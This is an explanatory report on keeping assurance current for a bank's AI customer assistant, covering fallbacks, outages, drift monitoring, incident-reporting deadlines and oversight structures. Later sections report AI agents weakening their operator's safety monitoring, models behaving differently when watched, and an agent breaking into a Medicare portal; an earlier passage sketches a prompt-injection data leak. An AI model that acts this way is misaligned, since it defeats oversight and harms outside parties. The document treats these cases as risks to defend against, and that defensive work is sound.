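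Automatic switching makes this easy to overlook, because software can send a question to an unapproved model without anyone deciding to do so. LLM Gateway, another company that connects customers to models, handled a separate suspension of Fable 5 more cautiously. It returned a clear error for requests to the model and stopped its routing software from choosing the model as a fallback. The bank could allow automatic switching between approved models and have the software return an error when none is available.

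### When the main model and the reserve fail together

A backup model from another provider doesn't help if both providers are down. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, with some of Grok's services disrupted for about three and a half hours. Anthropic first reported errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the errors ended by 9:16 and that OpenAI had a routing fault from about 7:43 to 8:17. A firm using Claude with ChatGPT as its backup could have had trouble with both for about 34 minutes.

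Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages. Anthropic blamed its infrastructure and OpenAI a routing error. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, had an outage at a Memphis data centre that also affected other companies using its computers, so the bank has reason to ask both its providers whose computers they rent. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, adds that users of Google's Gemini also reported problems, and that switching models does little when several services fail at once.

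Duke University's IT office posted updates for its users as each service recovered. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) shows that the office confirmed Claude was working again before it declared the OpenAI problem solved. The bank could post similar updates for its customers. A message giving the likely wait and a number for stolen cards would need no AI. For longer joint outages, the bank could keep a menu of fixed answers to its most common questions. If the menu resolved half of the 7,000 waiting queries, the queue would fall to 3,500.

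### Urgent security fixes and retesting

A security flaw presents the bank with a different dilemma. Installing a fix immediately changes a system the bank has already tested and approved, but retesting first gives attackers longer to use the flaw.

In the FCA's 2 September 2026 publication on frontier AI and cyber resilience, firms reported that AI was finding flaws in their software faster than they could respond. Experts might reject a substantial share of the findings, but the genuine ones could still overload the people who make and approve repairs. The models could also combine several minor flaws into a route for an attack, so some firms had stopped ranking flaws by severity alone and also considered how easily an attacker could use each one and which services would suffer.

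The FCA suggests that firms look for bottlenecks in patch testing and emergency change controls, and asks whether they can make urgent repairs while managing the risks of the changes themselves. It sets no new rules and gives no figures, so its findings show what worries firms rather than how often rushed repairs cause outages. The findings cover software in general, but a fix to an AI system needs extra care because it can change answers unrelated to the flaw. For example, Fable 5's new classifiers were meant to block misuse but could also block ordinary coding requests.

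Suppose someone finds that a carefully worded message can make the bank's assistant reveal another customer's balance. The bank should disconnect the assistant from customer accounts immediately. The assistant could still answer general questions, and staff would handle those about balances. Customers' data would then not be exposed while engineers write a new filter for hostile messages.

Before installing the filter, the bank could test it on 300 questions, most of them ordinary. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of ordinary questions, a test of 300 ordinary questions would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one such error. If it caused a serious failure in one answer in 1,000, a test of the same size would have only about a 26% chance of revealing one. The short test is therefore enough to justify using the filter temporarily, but the bank should complete the full 3,000-question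 test before reconnecting the assistant to customer accounts.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have a way to shorten this delay. In the United States, the maker of a medical device that contains AI can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect benefits and risks. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, the maker could retrain a model that reads X-rays to work with a new brand of scanner, but it couldn't use the plan to turn a tool for finding broken wrists into one that looks for cancer, because the device has to keep its intended use.

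The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. If a provider plans a change and includes it in the system's first conformity assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification and so doesn't require a new assessment.

Neither rule covers the bank's assistant, but the bank can copy the idea. It can't predict the next security flaw, but it can predict the kinds of repair it will need and have all four functions agree on the tests for each kind:

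| Change | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch to a server that doesn't affect the model, its instructions or its documents | Check that the service works and answers a few standard questions | The usual weekly test |
| Disconnecting a faulty function, such as account look-up | Check that customers can reach a person instead | Full test before reconnecting it |
| New filter for hostile messages | 300 questions, plus known attacks | Full test within five days, or remove the filter |
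| Switching to a reserve model that has passed the full test | Check that the approved version is running | Daily checks of its answers |
| Switching to any other model | Full test and a new go-live decision | As at launch |

The change in the second row needs the least testing because it only removes an ability. The bank still has to check it, since a customer who loses account look-up may have no other way to find out whether a payment arrived.

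A plan like this covers only changes that the bank makes or knows about. If the provider updates a filter on its own servers, the bank may learn of it from customers' complaints. The bank should ask for a contract that requires the provider to give notice of routine changes and to explain emergency changes within hours.

### Deciding beforehand

The bank needs to rank its priorities separately for each service. For the assistant, it might put protecting customers from serious harm and data leaks first, getting urgent queries to a person second, and answering routine queries last. For payments, keeping the service running would rank much higher, because a customer who can't pay for food or rent suffers serious harm. Legal duties don't belong in either ranking, since the bank can't waive them.

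The ranking should apply to limits that the bank has already set, so safety takes priority over continuity only when failures exceed the 0.1% limit. If safety came first without any limit, a single wrong answer would justify closing the assistant for good.

The bank also has to choose what error rate, measured over what period, will trigger a switch to the reserve. On 16 July 2026, Fable 5 had a fault that lasted four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) gives an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of 30.85%. If the bank had switched only when the average for the whole incident passed 5%, it would have kept using the model while nearly a third of requests failed. A rule based on the last ten minutes would have triggered a switch at the peak, but it might also have caused repeated switching as the error rate changed. To prevent that, the bank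 could require an hour of normal service before switching back.

One named person should decide whether to stop, continue or switch. Shelby argues that a senior manager who can't describe the fallback for a critical AI system has "an accountability gap". The on-duty manager, who can already stop the assistant, could also bring in an approved reserve. Using an unapproved model would need approval from the executive accountable for customer outcomes. For payments, where stopping does immediate harm, the bank might want that executive to approve a shutdown as well. Both people need deputies because a decision may be needed out of hours. The order to withdraw Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, 10:21 p.m. in London.

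## How is the assurance kept current once the system is live?

The bank's approval of its customer assistant covers one version of the system, in known conditions, on one date. Some of those conditions may change within a week even if nobody at the bank changes anything, and the assurance case then no longer matches the live system. *AssuranceOps*, a proposal from the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, attributes much of this mismatch to organisations writing their assurance cases late, maintaining them by hand and updating them only occasionally.

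### Why an approval goes out of date

The Smith Institute advises organisations to treat drift as an expected condition. At the bank, drift in customers' questions is only one of the changes to expect:

| What changes | Example | First sign | What the bank must check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions | The bank starts offering mortgages | More questions that match no document | Answers on the new subject |
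| The supplier's model | The provider replaces the model or adds a filter | A new version number, or different answers in the weekly test | Every claim that relies on tests of the old model |
| The users | Staff approve the assistant's drafts without reading them | Approval times fall | Whether staff still catch planted errors |
| Tools and permissions | The assistant gains the power to refund fees | A change request | Security, spending limits and ways to reverse a refund |
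| The law | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027 | A date in the crosswalk | The credit model's records |

Changes in users' behaviour are easy to miss because the software stays the same. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, collects specialists' views from three workshops and 87 papers. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way people change their behaviour as they use an AI system. DNV similarly worries that ships' crews may come to rely on automation in unsafe ways.

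A new permission can make old test results misleading even if they are still accurate. The bank accepts up to 10 serious failures a day from an assistant that can only write text, but once the assistant can issue refunds, some of those failures could lead to incorrect payments.

### From a signal to a new decision

Many engineering teams already automate the testing, release and monitoring of their models, a practice known as MLOps. They can use it to detect when a model's accuracy has fallen. DNV wants to add a link from each such event to the claims it affects, so that a team can see which evidence is still valid and which it must replace.

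For the bank, the loop might run like this:

1. *Signal.* The daily checks find more wrong answers about overdrafts.
2. *Affected claim.* The evidence register shows that the safety sub-claim, that wrong answers rarely cause serious harm, relies on the overdraft tests.
3. *Decision.* The on-duty manager sends overdraft questions to the contact centre and leaves the rest of the assistant running.
4. *Revalidation.* Engineers find an outdated fee document, correct it and repeat the overdraft tests.
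5. *Updated evidence.* The register receives the new results, marks the old ones as superseded and records who decided what.

Without a shared register, somebody would have to search four files at the second step. If the manager decides to change nothing, the register should record that decision and the reason for it, or the next reviewer may assume nobody looked.

DNV expects firms to save money by repeating assurance only for the modules that a change affects. In its example, an autonomous ship can navigate safely in fog if its vision model copes with poor visibility and its navigation system remains robust. Engineers who retrained the vision model could therefore reuse some of their evidence about the navigation system. But DNV says that hazards can come from interactions between the parts of a system, so the engineers would still need some tests of the whole ship. DNV, which publishes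 the recommended practice behind the method, gives no figures from a live system to show how much work the method saves.

Retraining needs the same loop, even when it is meant as an improvement. The Smith Institute suggests replaying past scenarios, retesting unusual cases and updating the evidence each time. It also says organisations should base their thresholds for investigating, retraining or suspending a system on the risk they can tolerate, "not convenience". Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to re-evaluate a system or what should trigger a re-evaluation, so the bank has to choose its own triggers.

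### What to monitor for each function

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, five of which correspond roughly to the four functions:

| Function | What the bank could measure | Nearest categories |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Wrong answers in a daily sample; attempts to obtain other customers' data | Functionality; security |
| Explainability | Share of disputed answers that staff can trace; whether similar cases still get similar explanations | Human factors |
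| Resilience | Failed requests, response times and spare capacity at the contact centre | Operational |
| Compliance | Missing notices to customers, expired waivers and late reports | Compliance |

The sixth category, large-scale impacts, has no obvious owner among the four. For example, if older customers gave up contacting the bank after it introduced the assistant, every measure in the table could still look healthy. To detect the change, somebody would have to compare who contacts the bank now with who did before.

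One measure can be useful to several teams. Suppose the share of conversations that customers transfer to a person rises from 5% to 8%, or from 500 a day to 800. The safety team would want to know whether customers had stopped trusting the answers. The resilience team would be concerned about the contact centre's workload, which would grow by 30 hours a day if each of the 300 extra conversations took six minutes. The explainability team could read the transferred conversations in which customers had asked "why?", and the compliance team would have evidence that customers can reach a person.

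People also have an incentive to manipulate a shared measure. Workshop participants mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the project team's bonus depended on fewer transfers, the team could hide the button for requesting a person, and all four functions would receive a misleading figure.

Some measures arrive too late to be much use on their own. Staff can check an answer about fees the same day, but the bank may not learn for a year or more whether a borrower will default. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes the correct answers for live systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The bank should also watch for earlier signs that the credit model is going wrong, such as a change in the mix of applicants. The Smith Institute also suggests checking whether the model's stated confidence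 still matches how often it is right, and whether its explanations remain stable.

### How soon can the bank tell that errors have doubled?

Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are normally wrong, mostly in minor ways, and staff check a random 200 of its 10,000 daily answers. If the error rate rises to 4%, the assistant gives 200 more wrong answers a day.

| Answers checked | Errors expected at 2% | Errors expected at 4% | Chance of reaching the higher number if the rate is still 2% | Extra wrong answers by then |
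|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one day) | 4 | 8 | 5% | 200 |
| 600 (three days) | 12 | 24 | 0.1% | 600 |
| 1,400 (one week) | 28 | 56 | Below 0.001% | 1,400 |

One day's sample is weak evidence that the error rate has changed. Even if the rate had stayed the same, staff would find eight or more errors on about one day in 20. If it had doubled, they would have only a 55% chance of finding that many on a given day. A week's sample would leave almost no doubt, but by then the assistant would have sent customers about 1,400 more wrong answers than usual.

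After a day with eight errors, staff could take another 400 of that day's answers from the logs and check them in under seven hours, instead of waiting a week. They would expect eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If the old rate still held, they would find 16 or more less than 1% of the time.

Counting errors by subject also helps. About 500 of the daily questions concern overdrafts, so a sample of 200 should contain about ten of them. If all the extra errors were about overdrafts, roughly 42% of the overdraft answers would be wrong, and staff could expect to find four wrong answers among the ten. At the normal error rate, four or more would be wrong only about once in 30,000 such samples. The overdraft figures alone would therefore justify action on the first day, even though that day's total could be put down to chance.

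The weekly test can then help find the cause, which the live sample can't identify on its own. The test's questions stay the same, so a fall in its score suggests the model or the bank's documents have changed. If the score stays steady while errors in live answers rise, customers are probably asking about something new. The bank still needs the live sample because the weekly test can't detect new questions.

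### What can software check by itself?

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao's paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), proposes using software to keep much of an assurance case up to date. Each test result goes into a standard record called a *formal safety assertion*. The record contains the property tested, the measure, the result, the test conditions, a description, a link to the evidence and a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the tested file). If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches, so nobody can attach an old result to a new version by mistake.

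This would work well for the bank's own documents and instructions. But the bank can't calculate the language model's hash, because the provider holds the file. It would have to rely on the version number the provider reports, backed up by the weekly test.

Software can also work out how a change affects other claims. Zhao's example is a chatbot that, like the bank's assistant, looks up documents before it answers. When engineers add 2,000 new documents with an accuracy score of 80% to 8,000 with a score of 95%, the software calculates a weighted average of 92%. It then rechecks only the parts of the system that depend on the documents and reuses its earlier results for the rest. Under a separate rule, a model's performance score is accepted only if the model's training finished properly.

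The average holds only if users need all the documents equally often. If half the questions concerned the new documents, the figure would be 87.5%. Such a share is quite likely, because organisations tend to add documents on subjects that people have started asking about.

In the last part of the example, software checks 1,000 of the live chatbot's answers and detects that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. A rate of 3% or more breaks the policy and alerts the engineers, and above 4% the software also restores the previous version of the chatbot. Zhao suggests that the errors rose because users had moved on to subjects the documents didn't cover well. If so, restoring the previous version would probably not help, since its documents are unlikely to cover those subjects any better. An automatic response should be safe whatever the cause. For example, the software could send unfamiliar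 questions to staff until an engineer has investigated.

The chatbot example illustrates how the rules fit together, but it doesn't show that they would catch faults in a real service. Zhao accepts that some properties are hard to measure. For these, an expert signs a review, and the software blocks the release until it finds the signature.

A second language model could also review every answer, which staff can't do. Suppose it reviews all 10,000 answers a day, catches 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. When 2% of the answers are wrong, it flags about 650, of which only 160 are real errors. When 4% are wrong, it flags about 800. Normal day-to-day variation would be about 25 flags, so a jump of 150 would stand out on the first day. The checker can therefore detect a change in the error rate, even though its judgement of any single answer is unreliable. A change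 in customers' questions could also alter how often it flags correct answers, so staff should confirm the rise with their own sample.

The bank can use software to compare versions, count errors, raise alarms and mark evidence as expired. People still have to decide whether a wrong answer is serious, why errors have risen and whether the claim itself is still the right one. For example, they would have to notice if the bank's definition of a "routine question" had become too broad, because a dashboard would not show this.

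### When an agent can damage the evidence

The bank's assistant writes answers and can't change or delete the records of them, but an AI agent that operates other software may be able to. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. An agent can do this without a hostile aim. It may delete logs when told to free up disk space, or switch off an alarm when told to clear the list of errors that the alarm reports.

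Monitoring is part of the evidence that a system is safe, so an agent that can alter the monitoring can make its own assurance case worthless, and the daily figures might even improve as a result. Rao and colleagues also cite research warning that a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is watching. If so, good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it will behave in live use.

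If the bank lets its assistant refund fees, the payments system should keep its own record of refunds, which the assistant has no permission to edit, and software should compare that record with the assistant's log every night. If the payments system shows 120 refunds and the assistant's log shows 117, the bank should suspend refunds until it has explained the other three, even if all three customers deserved their money. Rao and colleagues point out that logs from systems spread over many computers are often fragmented and hard to combine. A nightly comparison gives late entries time to arrive.

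Missing data should count as a failed check. If the monitor receives no records for ten minutes during a busy afternoon, refunds should stop. Only a named person outside the project team should be able to change what the monitor records, and the assistant's account should have no access to those settings.

Staff also need to test the monitor. Each week they could send ten improper refund requests through a dummy account, approve them on purpose and see whether the monitor flags them. Ten requests would almost certainly expose a monitor that missed half of all improper refunds, but would have only a 65% chance of exposing one that missed a tenth, so the bank should combine the results over several weeks.

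### One incident, several deadlines

A fault in a live system can also start several legal clocks. Suppose the Dublin subsidiary built its own credit model, and in February 2028 a faulty update mixes up applicants' records. The model refuses some people because of strangers' data, and the refusal letters reveal the strangers' incomes. Staff discover the fault at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 February. At 3 p.m. they classify it as a major incident under DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance. If the subsidiary uses all the time available, its timetable looks like this:

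| Latest time | Rule | What it must send |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 February, 7 p.m. | DORA: 4 hours after classification, and normally within 24 hours of discovery | First notice to the financial supervisor |
| Thursday 10 February, 9 a.m. | GDPR: 72 hours after discovery | Breach notice to the data-protection authority |
| Thursday 10 February, 7 p.m. | DORA: 72 hours after the first notice | Intermediate report |
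| Tuesday 22 February | AI Act: 15 days after discovery | Serious-incident report |
| Friday 10 March | DORA: one month after the intermediate report | Final report |

The DORA periods come from technical standards that the EU adopted in October 2024 and published in February 2025. The AI Act's periods come from Article 73 as adopted in 2024. Its 15 days are a maximum, and the limits are shorter for deaths and for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The Act requires a report on the mix-up only if it counts as a serious incident, for example because it broke EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the leak had come from the customer assistant instead, the AI Act would probably not require a report, because the assistant is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

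The reporting deadlines run from different moments, so the incident record needs the exact times at which staff discovered the fault and classified it. The reports can share one account of the facts, but somebody should compare them before they go out, so that the subsidiary doesn't tell one authority that no personal data leaked and another that it is still investigating.

According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the European Commission proposed simplifying this in November 2025 with a single EU portal for reporting incidents, on the principle of "report once, share many". The proposal would also limit GDPR breach notices to high-risk cases and extend the deadline to 96 hours, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, which would give the subsidiary in the example until Friday morning.

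National governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the EU portal in favour of reporting points in each country (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). There would also be an information point at EU level (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its position, so the existing rules still apply. Compliance teams should check the current rules at the source, since a guide from the analytics company SealMetrics presents the proposed higher GDPR threshold as if it were already law.

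The reform may not merge all the reports in the table. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that the Commission's proposal didn't include AI incidents. The law firm Taylor Wessing also leaves the AI Act off its list of affected reporting rules.

### The Medicare portal breach

A reporting deadline does little good if nobody notices the incident or the warning goes to the wrong place. Both happened in Australia in 2026, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the country's parliament.

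On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of past agent runs. The company didn't notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, at least 29 days after that.

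OpenAI emailed its warning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours, even though the agency had an operations centre that worked around the clock. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). A reporting duty that covered only leaks of personal data might therefore not have applied.

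A 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI learned of the breach would have removed most of the 29-day delay but none of the 54 days before it. OpenAI needed better monitoring to shorten that earlier period. An alarm after the agent's failed attempt on the first body might have stopped the agent before it reached Medicare.

The bank can prepare for both kinds of delay. Its contract could require the provider to report incidents to a staffed telephone line within a set number of hours, including incidents that involve no personal data. Outsiders who find a fault won't know about that line, so the bank should also send a realistic test warning to its public security address, ideally on a Friday evening, and time how long it takes to reach the on-duty manager.

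### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

Much of this depends on logs. Staff can't check another 400 answers from Monday if the bank deleted them that night, and OpenAI could find the Medicare breach only because it had records of past runs to review. But the logs of a bank's assistant also contain customers' debts, illnesses and bereavements, often in the customers' own words, so keeping more logs gives a thief or a curious employee more to read.

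Replacing names with codes reduces the risk of someone being identified but does not remove it. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details of activity could identify someone even when the code reveals nothing. A customer who mentions a rare illness and a small village may be easy to recognise. Privacy promises can also stop a provider from sharing its logs with the organisations that need them to investigate a fault.

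EU law gives special protection to data about matters such as health and religion. The proposed reform would exempt AI developers and operators from some of these restrictions when such data ends up in their systems by accident. But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May 2026, says this exemption should not cover sensitive data that people type into a live system. Governments have since agreed a later text, and the reform isn't yet law. The bank would be unwise to rely on the exemption when designing its logging, because it may never apply to customers' messages.

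It could instead keep different records for different periods:

| Record | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily counts of errors, transfers and failures, without names | Several years | All four functions |
| Conversations, with codes in place of names and account numbers | Six months | Staff who check answers |
| The list that matches codes to customers, stored separately | Six months | Complaints staff, for one case at a time |
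| Full records of conversations affected by an incident | Until the case and any legal claims are over | Investigators |

Complaints staff can use the separate list to trace a disputed answer without revealing to every checker whose conversation it was. Software can also remove unneeded details, such as card numbers, before storing the text.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, generally requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws, including data-protection law, provide otherwise. The assistant probably falls outside that rule, so the bank has to justify its own retention period. It could start from how long it usually takes to discover faults. If most complaints arrive within three months, keeping logs for six leaves a reasonable margin. Under a 30-day limit, the bank would have deleted the evidence of a fault that took 54 days to discover.

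## Should one team own the programme, and does joining the functions work?

The bank now has an on-duty manager who can stop the assistant, an executive who approves waivers and four functions that use one register, but nobody owns the whole programme. If the safety and compliance teams disagree about a waiver, somebody needs the authority to decide, and somebody who had no part in that decision then needs to review it.

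The bank could merge the four functions into one AI assurance team, or leave the specialists in their own departments and have them share the register and the go-live gate. A third option, common in finance, is the *three lines model*, in which the people who run a system manage its risks, separate overseers challenge how they do it, and internal auditors examine the work of both.

| Arrangement | Who can block a release | Who settles conflicts | Who checks the checkers |
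|---|---|---|---|
| One merged team | The head of the team | The head of the team | Nobody, unless internal audit or an outsider does |
| Specialists with a shared register and gate | Any function whose minimum condition the system misses | The executive in charge of the gate | Internal audit, if it stays out of the decision |
| Three lines | Management, and the overseers if the board gives them a veto | The chief executive, then the board | Internal audit, which reports to the board |

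These arrangements can overlap. A bank that uses the three lines model still has to choose whether its overseers form one team or four.

### The case for a single team

Some risks go unnoticed because they fall between teams. The Bank of England's *AI Public-Private Forum final report* (February 2022) describes firms that applied resilience requirements to their live systems but not to model retraining. Their risk teams weren't checking whether retraining could survive the loss of a computer, and this caused problems at some firms. The forum, a discussion group that the Bank and the FCA ran with industry, expected that combining the data-science, software-engineering and model-risk teams would help. A shared register of live services might not have revealed the gap, because it would have had no entry for retraining.

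According to the forum, most oversight functions are also small, and it is unrealistic to expect model-risk specialists to be experts in every AI risk. A single firm-wide function could examine every model, including those from suppliers, and add up the risks across departments. It could set one standard where business areas might otherwise set several.

A merged team would duplicate less work. Suppose each of the bank's four functions sends the provider 100 questions, of which 60 appear on all four lists and 40 appear on no other list. One team would send 220 questions instead of 400. Separate teams could save as much by sharing a questionnaire, though they would have to agree on its wording.

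But the forum found that people with combined skills are hard to hire. If the bank merged the staff it already has, seven people in a team of ten might come from model risk. They would probably test the assistant's accuracy thoroughly and think less about whether the contact centre could replace it on a busy Monday. The central AI group in the Financial Stability Board's example overlooked the same kind of question.

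A merged team can also hide disagreements. When the safety and resilience teams report to different executives, an objection from either is likely to reach the go-live record. In a merged team, the head can settle the objection in conversation, and the board may never learn of it. The bank could reduce this risk by letting any specialist record an objection and take it to the board's risk committee.

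### Specialists who share a register

Shelby would put AI resilience under the operational resilience function because that function already maps the firm's important services and tests their impact tolerances. Adding AI systems to that work takes less effort than repeating it in a separate AI-risk department. UK rules also make a named senior manager accountable for these services, and Shelby argues that this accountability extends to the AI inside them. An AI ethics committee may have no such manager. Model-risk specialists would keep their own job and share their measurements of drift.

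Shelby argues for the arrangement, but the paper doesn't report on a firm that has tried it. One weakness, which Shelby doesn't discuss, is that a resilience manager whose bonus depends on uptime has a reason to keep a harmful assistant running. The bank could give that manager ownership of the fallback while the safety team keeps its power to stop the assistant.

The AI forum suggested a council of specialists from compliance, audit, research, data, model risk and other areas, chaired by a senior executive. It warned that a council could slow approvals and that its members might not share a vocabulary. A data scientist may call a model "robust" because it copes with misspelled questions, while a resilience manager takes the word to mean that the service survives an outage.

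Putting auditors on the council is the weakest part of the proposal. If they vote to launch the assistant in March, they can't give the board an independent opinion on that decision in September. They could attend the meetings without voting.

A council also needs somebody to answer for its decisions. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021) record that members wanted a central body to set standards but disagreed about whether one senior manager or several should be responsible for it. They didn't agree that a firm needs a chief AI officer, since some standards, such as telling customers about automated decisions, apply whether or not the firm uses AI. They did agree that each business area should answer for the outputs of the models it uses. At the bank, the head of lending would answer for the credit model and the head of customer service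 for the assistant, even if specialists had approved both systems.

### How the three lines model works

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts the model to companies that develop and deploy AI. The first line provides the product and manages its risks. The second line gives the first expert help, and monitors and challenges its work. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board.

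In the bank's case, the customer-service department and its engineers would be the first line, running the assistant, checking its answers and correcting its faults. Specialists in safety, explainability, resilience and compliance would be the second line, setting the conditions for launch and questioning the results. Internal auditors might check ten waivers a year to see whether anyone in the second line had examined the evidence before agreeing to them.

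According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the chief risk officer reports how much risk the company is running, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust those reports. For example, if the risk officer reported no serious failures in 3,000 test answers, the auditors would check whether the people who marked the answers could recognise a serious failure.

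In the standard model, the second line supports and challenges but is still part of management, and this role doesn't give it a veto. A bank that wants its compliance team to be able to stop a launch has to write that power into its own rules and decide who can overrule it.

Schuett collects several criticisms of the model. People in the first line often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Overseers may be too close to the people they oversee, know too little to challenge them, or see only what the first line chooses to show them. Extra layers cost money and slow decisions. Schuett also quotes two researchers who say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", so the extra layers may create a false sense of security.

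Other researchers have proposed four or even five lines of defence, and one version counts supervisors and outside auditors as the fourth. More lines wouldn't help much if everyone still relied on the same misleading file from the first line. The bank could address this more directly by giving overseers their own access to the assistant's logs, so they can choose which answers to examine.

### Popularity without proof

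The model is widespread. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions. Internal audit is the model's third line, so respondents may have overstated how fully their employers had adopted it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies had adopted the model, although they all seemed to have internal auditors.

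Schuett looked for evidence that the model reduces risk and found no high-quality studies. Researchers know more about internal audit on its own. One survey, which drew on 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This is weak evidence of safety, because managers who have just been through an audit have a reason to believe it was worthwhile. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud detection.

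In a study of Denmark's 500 largest companies, those that followed first- and second-line practices more closely had better financial results. Good oversight may have helped them, but profitable companies can also afford more of it, and profit is a poor measure of harm to customers.

The model failed to prevent past scandals, which counts against it, though Schuett notes that the firms involved may have implemented it badly. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* also describes poor implementation as a common obstacle. Poor implementation may explain the scandals, but it could be used to excuse any failure unless somebody defines good implementation in advance. The bank could write down what each line must do and have an outsider check it every year.

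### The forum's warning about independence

AI makes it harder to keep the first and second lines separate. The forum observed that some models change often, so developers and overseers have to build, test and monitor them in a continuous cycle. Frequent changes also increase the need for independent challenge. Skills shortages add to the difficulty, as first-line teams often lack experience of validation and second-line teams lack data scientists.

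The forum suggested more training and closer collaboration between the two lines, but warned that this would need significant investment, might change staff incentives and could "erode the independence" of the second line. It gave no examples of this loss of independence, but an overseer who had spent six months helping to build the assistant would find rejecting it awkward and might no longer notice its faults.

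One idea in the minutes would go further than collaboration by putting second-line teams inside business areas and having a firm-wide third line, such as compliance. Compliance normally belongs to the second line, so a firm that did this without keeping internal audit would have nobody to check the compliance function.

The forum's final report also shows why builders shouldn't decide how much checking they need. A *material change* to a model may send it through the entire approval process again, which takes time and money. No clear guidance defined a material change, so some developers and firms set the threshold high. If the bank's engineers could classify new instructions for the assistant as minor, they could avoid a full test without breaking any rule. The second line should classify the changes itself, or at least review a sample of those the engineers called minor.

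Overseers can use the same logs and attend the same briefings as engineers and still be independent, provided that they choose some of their own tests, report to a different executive and earn nothing extra when the assistant launches. A small bank that can't afford two sets of data scientists could hire an outside specialist to test its riskiest systems once or twice a year.

### The UK government's operating model

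*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), combines five existing frameworks into one plan for public services. It keeps specialists in separate roles but puts their evidence in a single pack. A service moves through four phases: a pilot, a managed beta with limited users, a beta with real users under controlled conditions, and live operation.

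Suppose a benefits office wants AI to sort claims by urgency. CDDO classes this as R3, the third of four risk tiers. In the pilot, the office has to compare the AI with a manual or rules-based alternative. In the managed beta, it tests whether staff can overrule the AI and carry on without it. Before launch, the system has to meet four minimum standards:

| Measure | Minimum standard for R3 |
|---|---|
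| Correct outputs on a held-out test | 92% |
| Largest gap in accuracy between protected groups | 5 percentage points |
| Unsupported claims in its answers | No more than 2% |
| Correct refusal of unsafe or irrelevant requests | 95% |

A service that falls below any of these has to pause. Departments can set stricter standards but need a central board's permission to set looser ones. CDDO also settles some conflicts between aims in advance by deciding how much risk the government will accept in each of nine categories. It is "averse" to security risk, for example, but "open" to technical risk above the minimum standards. Continuity of service isn't one of the nine, though the plan requires a fallback and a way to cope if the supplier fails.

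Three bodies share control. The service team runs the system and maintains the evidence, a departmental assurance board controls the phase gates, and a governance board sets the acceptable level of risk and commissions outside audits. Each service also has a senior responsible owner, one named person accountable for it.

The plan is unclear about who can block a launch. In the description of the three bodies, the assurance board approves launches, but in the chart of responsibilities, the senior responsible owner is accountable for the decision and the board is only consulted. If the owner wanted to launch the benefits system and the board objected, the board could stop the launch under the description, while the owner could go ahead under the chart. A department should settle this before its first disputed launch.

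Oversight is also not fully independent, because the data-protection officer is accountable for each service's privacy assessment and sits on the governance board, and so could end up overseeing their own work. The most dangerous systems, in tier R4, need independent assurance and an external audit, though.

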